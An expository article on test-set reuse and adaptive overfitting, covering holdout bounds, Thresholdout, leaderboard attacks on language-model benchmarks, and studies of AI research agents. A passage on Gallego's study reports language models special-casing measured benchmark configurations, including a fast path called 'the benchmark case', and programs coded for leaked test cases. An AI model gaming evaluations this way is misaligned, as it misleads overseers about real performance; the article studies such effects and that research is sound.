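The 75% reflects both adaptive choice and ordinary multiple testing, because the uncorrected evaluator accounted for neither. If every model were exactly on the borderline, 50 independent tests at the 10% level, all fixed in advance, would produce at least one false approval 99.5% of the time. The simulated rate is lower, probably because the submissions were similar to one another and many were clearly worse than the original. To isolate the effect of feedback, Feng and colleagues would have needed a comparison run with 50 changes chosen without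 feedback.

The second simulation measured how many good updates each procedure approved. The developer refitted a model as new data arrived and submitted it only when approval seemed more likely than not. There were 800 test observations and up to 15 submissions.

| Procedure | Average approvals |
|---|---|
| Equal correction | 2 |
| Uneven shares, passed on after approval | 4.5 |
| Same, with adjustment for similar models in a run of fails | 5 |
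| Same, with adjustment for similarity to a fixed plan | 5.5 |

The last approved model had an average AUC of 0.80 under the best procedure and 0.75 under the equal correction. Most of the gain came from recycling, which has nothing to pass on unless a submission is approved.

Feng and colleagues also tried the procedures on hospital records, using a model that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure in intensive-care patients 30 minutes ahead. They trained the first version on 40 admissions, refitted it as more arrived, and tested up to 15 updates on the same 500 admissions. An update had to improve the AUC and keep its average predicted risk within 5 percentage points of the actual rate. The procedures ranked in the same order as in the simulation but differed less, because the model improved quickly at first and later updates could improve it only a little.

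## What changes when more than one bit is released

The blood-pressure model had to meet two requirements, but its developer was told only whether the evaluator had approved each update. After a rejection, a developer will want to know which requirement the model missed and by how much, but releasing those details uses up the test set faster.

### A verdict for each criterion

Suppose an evaluator tests every model for accuracy, safety and cost, and releases a separate verdict on each. Three verdicts have 2³ = 8 possible combinations, so each model in the tree has eight possible successors instead of two. With d criteria and H models, there are at most 2^(dH) feedback histories. Each model also has d measurements that could overshoot, so the sample size becomes

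n = (dH ln 2 + ln(d/δ)) / (2ε²)

Hoeffding's inequality needs every measurement to lie between 0 and 1, so the evaluator has to cap the cost per case and rescale it.

The table shows how many examples 32 models and five criteria require, at a tolerance of 5 points and δ = 0.0001.

| What the developer hears about each model | Possible answers | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 1 | 2,858 |
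| Whether it passed all five criteria | 2 | about 6,600 |
| The first criterion it failed, in a fixed order | 6 | about 13,600 |
| A verdict on every criterion | 32 | about 24,300 |

(Counting the tree exactly, instead of rounding up to 2^(dH), saves about 700 examples in the last row.)

With a single combined verdict, testing five criteria takes hardly more examples than the 6,279 needed for one. If the evaluator only wants to avoid passing a model that truly fails some criterion, 6,279 are enough. For example, a model that truly fails on safety can pass only with a lucky safety score, however well it does on the other criteria.

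Retiring the test set at the first full pass also has little benefit when verdicts are separate. With a combined verdict, that rule reduces the requirement from 6,600 examples to 2,858. With five separate verdicts, it saves only about 200 examples, because 31 of the 32 combinations are still possible while the set is in use.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Test accuracy on n examples can take n + 1 values, so with 1,843 examples a score can reveal almost 11 bits. Most of these values are very unlikely for any given model, so the average is lower, about 6 bits for a model with a true accuracy of 85%. The score of an 80% model also reveals about 6 bits, but its pass/fail result at an 85% cut-off reveals practically nothing because the model will almost certainly fail.

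History counting still works, but the tree is much larger. For 32 models, a 5-point tolerance and δ = 0.0001, the evaluator needs about 71,000 examples to release exact scores. Rounding the scores to whole percentage points lowers this to about 30,500, and rounding to the nearest 5 points lowers it to about 20,700.

Rounding reduces the count but does not stop a determined developer. Blum and Hardt's boosting attack takes a majority vote among random lists that scored well. They prove that it works whenever the released scores are within 1/√n of the exact ones. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is fine enough for the attack to work on test sets of up to ten billion labels.

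Much coarser rounding defeats the attack on coin-flip labels, because every random list then gets the same displayed score of 50%. On a real task, the developer can get around this. Suppose a model is right on 85% of cases with two possible labels, and the evaluator rounds scores to the nearest 5 points. The displayed score then drops from 85% to 80% when accuracy falls below 82.5%. By inverting a random 3.6% of the model's answers, the developer lowers its accuracy to about 82.5%, where either score is equally likely to appear. Each displayed score then works like a pass/fail verdict on that random choice of answers, and the developer can combine many of these verdicts by voting. Rounding puts a boundary just below almost any model's accuracy, so the developer can usually reach one, whereas a single pass mark can be out of reach.

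*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) describes the same problem in scientific research, where the released number is usually a p-value, the chance of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. In the paper's example, a scientist looks for a combination of variables that correlates with an outcome, but none of the variables is actually related to it. A hypothesis passes if its measured correlation, which is not rescaled to a maximum of 1, exceeds 1.

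Suppose a scientist tests 1,000 variables on 100 observations. Each variable has a measured correlation of about 0.08, positive or negative, so all 1,000 single-variable tests fail by a wide margin. But the scientist can learn the direction of each chance correlation from the p-values. A combination that gives every variable equal weight, with its sign set to match, has a measured correlation of about 2.5 and passes easily. If the scientist had seen only that all 1,000 tests failed, they would not have known which signs to use.

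Nakkiran and Błasiok therefore recommend releasing only whether each hypothesis passed, and stopping after a few passes. Scientists who need a p-value for publication can compute it on separate data reserved for that purpose.

### Thresholdout

Some developers need numbers, for instance to see how far a model has overfitted its training data. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm for them called Thresholdout. It uses the training set the developer already has, and gives details about the holdout only when results on the two sets disagree.

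The developer can ask about anything that has an average between 0 and 1 over the examples, such as a model's accuracy. The evaluator chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget B, adds random noise to the threshold, and then handles each question as follows:

1. Compute the average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. Compare the difference between them with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise to the comparison.
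3. If the difference is smaller, return the training average.
4. If it is larger, return the holdout average plus random noise, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 4 points, a developer whose model scores 87% in training and 86% on the holdout will usually get the answer 87%. The developer could have computed that number without the holdout, so they learn only that the two scores are roughly the same. If the model scores 95% in training and 86% on the holdout, the answer will be close to 86%, and the budget falls by one.

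Dwork and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables. The labels were coin flips, unrelated to any variable, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was at least one standard deviation from zero on both sets. The analyst then built a classifier that took a vote among up to 500 of these variables, chosen by how strongly they correlated with the label on the training set.

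With an ordinary holdout, the classifier with 500 variables had an average accuracy of over 63% on both the training set and the holdout across 100 runs. A simple calculation gives a similar figure for the holdout. About 5% of worthless variables pass both checks by luck, which is about 500 of the 10,000. Each has a chance correlation with the holdout labels of about 1.5 standard deviations, and a majority vote over 500 such variables correctly labels 63% of the holdout.

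The analyst then repeated the procedure with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 0.04. For most variables the two correlations differed by less than the noisy threshold, so the analyst saw the training value again and learned almost nothing about the holdout. The final classifier's actual holdout score showed essentially no overfitting. The accuracy Thresholdout reported could still be off by up to 4 points, because it returns the training figure whenever the gap is smaller than that.

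In another version of the experiment, 20 variables had a weak real link to the label. A vote among only those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so its noise did not hide the real pattern.

### Why noise protects where counting bits cannot

Adding noise to a score does not tighten the history-counting bound. For any fixed values of the noise, the noisy score is still a function of the test set with just as many possible values, so the tree of possible histories is no smaller.

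Adding noise to the scores makes each released number less informative about individual examples. In the boosting attack with 4,000 coin-flip labels, the scores of random lists have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and 400 exact verdicts inflate the final score by 10 points. If the evaluator adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points to each score, the developer can barely tell lucky lists from unlucky ones, and the inflation falls to about 2 points. The developer could average out the noise by resubmitting the same list, but reducing it to 0.8 points would take about 26 submissions per list. The noise also makes the released scores less accurate, and the worst of the 400 will be off by about 12 or 13 points.

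Differential privacy formalizes this idea by limiting how much any single example can influence the answer, and the Shaky Ladder also relies on this limit. Dwork and colleagues point out that limiting influence is different from limiting the answer's length. A differentially private answer can have any number of digits and still reveal very little about any single example, whereas a one-bit answer could be the exact label of one test item.

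Privacy loss also grows more slowly than the bit count as answers accumulate. If swapping one test example for another changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^a, with a small, then the exponent for m answers together grows roughly as a√m, because the leaks from different answers partly cancel. The total number of bits is proportional to m. This is why noise allows accurate answers to roughly n² adaptive questions from n examples, while history counting allows a number proportional to n.

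No efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions using a test set of n examples. Hardt and Ullman (2014) first put the limit at about n³ questions in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*. A few months later, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered it to the order of n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. An efficient method therefore needs a test set of at least the order of √k examples to answer k adaptive questions accurately.

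Both proofs use a developer who knows the whole population but not which n cases the evaluator drew. The method comes from watermarking, where a film company gives every customer a slightly different copy so that it can trace a pirated version back to the customers who made it. Here, each question assigns a yes or no to every case in the population, and encryption prevents the evaluator from reading these values outside the sample. Accurate answers must then reflect the values in the sample, so the developer can gradually identify its members by comparing the answers with the values assigned to each case. Once the developer knows the sample, they can easily find a question on which the sample is unrepresentative of the population.

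Hardt and Ullman's developer needs about n² questions to identify each member of the sample, so about n³ in total. Steinke and Ullman use a watermark that adapts as the developer identifies members, which lets the developer recover nearly the whole sample with about n² questions in total.

The result assumes that the evaluator's method runs in a reasonable time and that secure encryption is possible. Neither assumption is needed if each example has on the order of n² attributes. Few real developers know their population this well, so √k limits what an evaluator can guarantee to every developer, but we can infer little from it about a typical project.

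The guarantees for noise require very large test sets. With 32 questions, a 5-point tolerance and a failure probability of 0.0001, Dwork and colleagues' theorem for Thresholdout requires about 8.6 million holdout examples, even with the smallest possible budget of one, while pass/fail verdicts need 6,279. The proof keeps the noise to about 0.004 percentage points so that all the answers stay accurate. Noise that small hides a single example only if the test set is so large that the example hardly affects the average.

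Dwork and colleagues say that the parameter values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used lower values than the proof requires. The experiment therefore shows that Thresholdout can work with 10,000 examples, but the proof's guarantee does not apply there. Nakkiran and Błasiok add that Thresholdout can handle only about n² questions on which the developer has overfitted the training data, whereas their pass/fail rule allows a number of failed hypotheses that grows exponentially with n.

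### Many ways to be best

The Ladder releases new information only when a submission beats the best earlier one, so its protection depends on such improvements being rare. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail on a benchmark with several criteria, because users who weight the criteria differently will disagree about which model is best.

In one example, three models submitted in turn have these error rates on two tasks: 10% and 90%, then 40% and 40%, then 90% and 10%. If both tasks count equally, the second model beats the first, and the third doesn't beat the second. If only the second task counts, the third model beats both earlier ones. An evaluator who supports both rankings has to release new information for every submission.

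Allouah and Duchi analyse an evaluator who reports only the best true score so far, under whatever weighting a user requests. For k submissions, d criteria and a fixed, small tolerance and failure probability, the number of test examples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

- log k, for any fixed d
- √k, once d is at least a constant times log k

Increasing the number of submissions, k, from a thousand to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Between the log k and √k regimes, the penalty for adaptive choice grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

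The proof of the √k part starts with a series of models, each the best so far under some weighting by a fixed margin. It then alters each model's scores slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to an arbitrary question about the population. Since the model is certain to be the new best under its weighting, the reported score reveals the answer. The leaderboard therefore answers one adaptive question per submission, so Steinke and Ullman's limit applies. The number of models that fit into such a series grows exponentially with d, so about log k criteria are enough for k questions.

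The √k requirement remains even if the evaluator hides the scores and names only the winner under each weighting. The developer can submit two models at a time, one whose score depends on the unknown quantity and one whose score is known, and find the unknown by repeated comparison. Restricting the weightings so that users can rank models on only one criterion at a time helps, because the √k requirement then appears only when the number of criteria is on the order of k.

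For a small number of criteria, Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder. It keeps a new set of scores only if they clearly improve on the best so far under at least one permitted weighting, and it adds noise to both the comparison and the scores it keeps. It must check every permitted weighting because a model that adds nothing under the current one may be the best under a later one. The number of examples required grows with log k, but it also grows steeply with the number of criteria, d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a 5-point tolerance is about 1,800 examples with one criterion and over 700,000 with five.

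### Attacks on language-model benchmarks

The theorem does not specify its constants, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine whether five or ten criteria are already too many. Allouah and Duchi tested this by attacking four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each, using existing models' published results on every item.

Each benchmark's items were divided into a part for choosing models, a part that gave feedback and a held-out part. The attacker picked two existing models with different strengths and submitted thousands of random "routers", each of which assigned each prompt to one of the two models. The final submission was a router that sent each prompt to the model chosen by most of the routers that had done well.

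The attacker received one of two restricted kinds of feedback. Under single-score feedback, the evaluator released a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Under multi-criteria feedback, the evaluator released a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one.

| Benchmark | Score gap, multi-criteria (points) | Score gap, single score (points) | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
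|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference during a run between the best published score and the best score on the held-out items. The reported value is the 90th percentile over 250 runs. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the feedback items but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any run.

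The difference comes from the amount of feedback. On HELM Capabilities, the evaluator released scores for about 1,000 random routers under multi-criteria feedback and for only about two under the single-score rule. On HELM Lite, it released scores for about 13,000 under multi-criteria feedback and almost none under the single-score rule.

Some of each gap is sampling error, especially on LiveBench, where feedback came from only 204 items. Comparing the two kinds of feedback is more informative because both used the same routers and items.

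Requiring a clear improvement lowered the false-winner rate. On HELM Capabilities, when a new submission had to beat all earlier ones by more than half a point under some weighting, the rate fell from 93% to 67% with multi-criteria feedback. With a single score and the same margin, it fell from 56% to 8%. Larger margins lowered the rates further, but eventually they also hid real improvements, which made the published scores less accurate.

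These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than most developers would make. Allouah and Duchi say their results do not show how often ordinary development runs into this problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the gains persist on fresh data.

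## How much overfitting is found in practice

Researchers first checked whether benchmark gains persist on fresh data by studying image classifiers, which developers had been testing on the same few public sets for years. In theory, 1,000 submissions using Acharya and Suresh's block method could inflate a score on 10,000 test images in ten equally common classes by about 5 points, even if the submitted models had no ability to classify images.

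### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) takes the ImageNet drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores.

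*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that the models that were newer and better on the old test set also did better on the new one. This counts against Roth's reading. If developers had been fitting the old set, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had seen the most earlier results. Instead, every model, old or new, scored lower on the new set, as would happen if its images were slightly harder.

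Kaggle contests make it possible to check for overfitting, because entrants see a running leaderboard during the contest but the final ranking uses separate data. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two for more than a hundred contests and, according to Bertran and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These studies examined past development, so they could not vary the feedback that developers received. With AI agents, a researcher can vary it by running the same agent on the same task under different release rules.

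### AI agents with one-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues ran the most direct test of one-bit feedback. They gave AI research agents, all running on the language model Claude Opus, eight tasks: two with tabular data, two in image classification, and one each in sentiment analysis, language modelling, image generation and predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Each agent edited a training script, trained a model, submitted it for scoring on hidden validation data, and used the result to decide what to try next.

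In one condition the agent received the exact score, and in the other it received a single bit indicating whether the model had beaten the agent's best so far. The experimenters ran each condition three times per task and measured the results on a separate holdout from which the agents received no feedback.

On all eight tasks, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as those that saw scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect from a single bit.

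On the five classification tasks, the one-bit Ladder's bound also gives a guarantee, again for 50 submissions, seven improvements and a failure probability of 0.05.

| Task | Validation examples | Final accuracy (%) | Guaranteed margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (synthetic) | 20,000 | 74.9 | 2.1 |
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9 | 1.2 |
| Sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0 | 2.0 |
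| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9 | 2.5 |

The gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within the margins. By chance alone, a fixed model's scores on two random sets of 5,000 images typically differ by about half a point if its accuracy is 94%, and scores on the larger sets in the other four tasks vary less. The 1.9-point gap is larger than chance usually produces, so it may include some overfitting.

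The experiment could have missed overfitting inherited from earlier research. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the validation and holdout sets were random halves of the benchmark's standard evaluation images. Researchers have published results on those images for years, and a language model trained on that literature has learned which techniques did well. If some of those techniques suit these particular images by luck, they raise the scores on both halves and leave the gap between them unchanged, so the gap measures only the overfitting that arose during the run.

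### Rebuilding a model from a short description

Bertran and colleagues also tested how much information the agents' final strategies contained. They examined all 41 models that set a new record among the agents that had seen numerical scores. For each, a second agent read the full log and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or fragments of words). A third agent then tried to rebuild the model from that description and the training data, without the code, the scores or the validation data.

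The rebuilt models matched 38 of the 41 originals. Agents given a blank description did only about as well as the first model of each run, so the descriptions carried information the agents needed. In a language-modelling example, 16 tokens were enough to specify the architecture, optimiser and batch size with no loss of performance, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens.

A rebuilt model counted as matching the original unless the original's score was more than 5% better in relative terms. If the original classifier had 94% accuracy, any rebuilt model above about 89.5% would count. The test can therefore rule out large overfitting but not a gap of one or two percentage points.

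The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description can carry about 530 bits, more than ten times as many as 50 verdicts. For 5,000 validation examples, the resulting bound allows a gap of almost 20 points. Bertran and colleagues call this bound loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although the agents wrote in a narrow technical shorthand.

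They also tried to cause overfitting, to check that the method could detect it. They told agents to maximise validation accuracy by any means and let them read the validation examples and labels. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that a model could memorise. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

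Agents working from 128-token descriptions could not reproduce the inflated results. The method flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the 64 others. But this stress test does not measure leakage through verdicts, because the agents overfitted by training directly on the validation examples, which is impossible when the evaluator keeps those examples hidden.

### Tuning on the test labels

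Some researchers choose a model's settings by its score on the same data they use to report results. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure how much this inflates the reported score. They used five benchmarks with eight architectures each, and did 30 runs per architecture. In each run, they trained 30 models with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed. They picked the model with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared the test scores of the two.

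| Benchmark | Labelled examples available | Average gain from choosing on the test set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.08–0.18 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.20–0.85 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 0.99–1.58 |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 4,000 | 0.72–1.56 |
| RTE (logical inference) | 2,767 | 1.26–2.81 |

The ranges cover the eight architectures. The gains were largest on the smallest benchmark, as expected if they came from luck. In 35 of the 40 cases, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the same architecture.

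When every architecture was free to use the test set, the rankings hardly changed. The winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and only two adjacent pairs swapped places. But when one architecture used the test set and its rivals did not, 18 of the 40 gained an unfair advantage, moving up at least one place.

None of the 30 settings in a run depended on an earlier score, so the developer chose from a list fixed in advance, which the plain union bound covers. The study therefore measures how much luck inflates the winning setting's score when there is no adaptive choice. Fregonara and colleagues warn that search methods that learn from earlier results could overfit more.

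Roth found a larger effect on 2,047 tabular datasets, half of which had fewer than about 1,900 rows. Choosing the best of ten configurations by its test score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, compared with choosing one at random. Part of that gain is real, because some configurations are better than others.

Comparing random seeds measures luck more cleanly, because models that differ only in their seed have similar true quality. Choosing the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.137 on samples of 50 rows, by 0.056 on 1,000 rows and by 0.005 on 10,000 rows. The fall was steepest between 2,000 rows (0.059) and 5,000 rows (0.007), probably in part because Roth used a different group of larger datasets from 5,000 rows upwards.

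### When faulty scoring looks like overfitting

AI research agents have sometimes appeared to overfit when the problem was how they were scored. On MLE-bench, which has agents compete in past Kaggle contests, earlier systems' test scores rose and then fell as their search went on. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this decline and then eliminated it by changing the scoring.

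In the earlier set-up, each agent chose its own validation split and reported its own score. A lucky split could make a poor model look good. A bug in the scoring code could produce a perfect score, which no correctly scored model could beat afterwards.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data once and used the same split for all agents. Agents trained on 80% of the data, and a separate program scored their models on a hidden 10% and returned only the score. The program used the remaining 10% only to choose the final submission.

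The main measure was the percentile an agent would have reached on the contest's human leaderboard. Agents averaged 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours with the new scoring, compared with 56.8 and 56.3 with self-reported scores.

The new scoring changed several things at once, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reusing data. In another comparison, which does isolate it, choosing the final model by the scores that the agents had been optimising gave almost the same test results as choosing it by the untouched 10%. If the agents had seriously overfitted the data that guided their search, choosing by the untouched data would have given clearly better models. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the evaluation caused the earlier decline, but they expect that real overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

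In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six kinds of agent on 18 machine-learning research tasks, with three 100-step runs of each agent on each task. Agents saw only validation scores. The gap between validation and test improvement averaged 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent, on a scale where 1 is usually the range from the worst possible score to the best.

Those gaps are small on that scale, but the average test improvement was only 0.13 to 0.19, so the gap was 13% to 30% of each agent's improvement. Zou and colleagues measured the absolute gap, so a model that did unexpectedly well on the test data adds as much to the average as one that did badly. The figures are therefore an unreliable guide to the amount of overfitting.

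One of the six agents, Autoresearch, keeps a change only if it improves the validation score. Such a loop can accumulate lucky gains, but Autoresearch's average gap of 0.033 was in the middle of the group.

### Programs written for the test cases

Gallego found the highest failure rate in these studies. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) had to speed up graphics-chip programs for 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. Each model worked in a loop that kept a new program only if it scored better on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winning program on a configuration the search had never used.

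In 53 of 65 runs, the winner was at least 5% faster than the original program on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53, or 30%, the gain did not carry over to the new configuration. Gallego examined each failure:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| A fast path for the measured configurations, with other cases left slow | 9 |
| A method that suited the data or problem sizes in the measured configurations | 3 |
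| Wrong results in cases the search never ran | 2 |
| A real improvement that the new configuration left no room to show | 2 |

In one cryptographic task, all the measured configurations used polynomials of degree 2. Claude Opus wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes. The program became 8.1 times as fast on the measured configurations, but ran at 0.9 times its original speed on the new configuration, which had degree 3.

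After every attempt, the models saw the speed and correctness of their program on each configuration, so the 30% is not an estimate of overfitting from pass/fail verdicts. By Gallego's count, ten rounds of this feedback on three configurations could reveal up to 1,920 bits, while ten verdicts reveal at most 10.

The new configurations also differed in kind from the measured ones, so they were not fresh examples from the same population. A model told only that the benchmark used degree 2 could have written the same fast path without any feedback. To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of knowing the degree, Gallego would have needed to compare these models with ones that received the task description but no scores.

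The 30% figure understates the true rate of special-casing. Three task descriptions revealed the new configuration by mistake, and four winning programs for those tasks contained code written specially for it. These programs passed the final check, so Gallego counted them as successes. The study used one chip and one run per task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the runs, one failure recurred through a different shortcut, and one of the original speed gains did not reappear.

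### Strategies with short descriptions

Most of these measurements fall well below what a determined attacker could achieve, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

Arora and Zhang (2021) proposed measuring how briefly a developer could describe the final model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing that depends on the test set. The length of that description in bits replaces the number of verdicts in the history-counting bound. If 100 bits are enough, the bound allows a gap of up to 2.7 points with 50,000 test examples and a failure probability of 0.05, however many verdicts the developer received.

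Experiments by Bertran and colleagues support this explanation. Short descriptions were enough to rebuild most of the ordinary models to within the 5% tolerance, but the gains from memorised validation examples disappeared.

The main difficulty is the expert's background knowledge. The name of an optimiser takes only a token or two because the agent that rebuilds the model learned its meaning in training. If researchers adopted that optimiser partly because it scored well on CIFAR-10, then the agent's training already contains some information about the CIFAR-10 test images, and the description length does not include it. Bertran and colleagues note that tasks built from data collected after the language model's training would avoid this problem.

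### Models that make the same mistakes

If models tend to be right and wrong on the same examples, testing many of them gives fewer separate chances of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

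They then calculated how many models an evaluator could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a tolerance of 1 point and a failure probability of 0.05. For models fixed in advance, an exact version of the plain union bound allows about 257,000. Accounting for the similarity raises this about fourfold, to roughly a million. But under the plain formula, testing four times as many models requires only 277 more examples at a 5-point tolerance.

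Similarity between models could help much more when developers get feedback, because the tree of possible models is so large. Mania and colleagues prove that if a small enough collection of models contains a close match for every model in the tree, the number of submissions a test set can support may grow quadratically. But they measured similarity only between models that people had built, and the theorem also requires it for the models that nobody built but that other feedback histories would have led to.

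Mania and colleagues note that two models that agree on 85% of images in this sense can still differ in accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points. For comparison, on the easier measure that allows five guesses per image, the leading ImageNet models of 2019 were about 17 points ahead of AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the field's rapid progress.

### Developers who forget

Zrnic and Hardt (2019) studied developers who cannot make full use of old results. If each new model depends only on the last ten verdicts and its position in the series, 1,000 submissions can lead to at most 1,000 × 2^10 different models, or about a million. At a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 0.0001, the evaluator then needs about 4,600 examples, instead of the 140,472 needed if each model could depend on all earlier verdicts.

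However, a developer can forget a verdict and still build on its consequences. If they keep every change that scores better, the current version of the model is a record of earlier verdicts. Autoresearch keeps only its current best version between steps, but that version can contain lucky gains from the entire run.

Forgetting also cannot explain why AI agents overfitted so little. Bertran and colleagues had their agents log every result and write notes after each attempt, so an agent could look up even its earliest feedback.

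### Large and infrequent improvements

Blum and Hardt suggested that developers mostly react when a model sets a record by beating the best one so far, and ignore the other results. In the runs of Bertran and colleagues with numerical feedback, agents made up to several hundred attempts at a task but set only four to eight records. If a developer responds only to records, 300 attempts with five records allow about 330 million possible histories, roughly as many as 28 pass/fail verdicts would allow if the developer responded to every one. Responding to all 300 verdicts would allow 2^300 histories.

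The agents could see every score, so they may have used more than the records. But the agents with one-bit feedback did just as well, so the extra detail helped little.

New records were rare, which also suggests that the agents were not accumulating tiny, worthless changes, because about half of those would have set records. When real differences between models are much larger than the noise in the scores, most verdicts are predictable and leak little about the test set.

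This protection may weaken as a developer runs out of large improvements. On 5,000 images, the score of a model with 94% accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Once the available improvements are smaller than that, many verdicts will depend on luck. Allouah and Duchi showed that the explanation also relies on having a single score.

Feldman and colleagues showed that overfitting is slower when there are many classes, but this can explain only part of the evidence. The census and sentiment tasks had only two labels each, yet their gaps were at most about a point.

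### How benchmarks limit feedback

Benchmark organisers commonly withhold the test labels, but this protects a result only if developers report scores on the hidden set. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, keeps its test labels on a leaderboard server. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the developers of the language models BERT and RoBERTa used GLUE's public development set both to choose models and to report results. Many developers who use ImageNet do the same with its public validation set. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, scores the model on that set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version.

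Kaggle protects its final ranking differently, by computing it on separate data. Entrants may overfit the running leaderboard, but they receive no feedback on the final data. The systems of Hambardzumyan et al. and Zou et al. do the same for AI agents, reserving test data on which the agents never receive scores.

The ARC Prize, a contest in which programs solve visual puzzles, used to rely on a single hidden test set. By 2024, its organisers had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With 100 tasks and a failure probability of 0.05, the tolerance is 12 points for one model fixed in advance and 25 points for 10,000 such models. If a single developer had received all 10,000 scores, history counting would give no guarantee.

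For the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers created two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. They used the first for the leaderboard during the 2025 contest and the second for the final ranking, so entrants received no scores on the second set until the contest ended.
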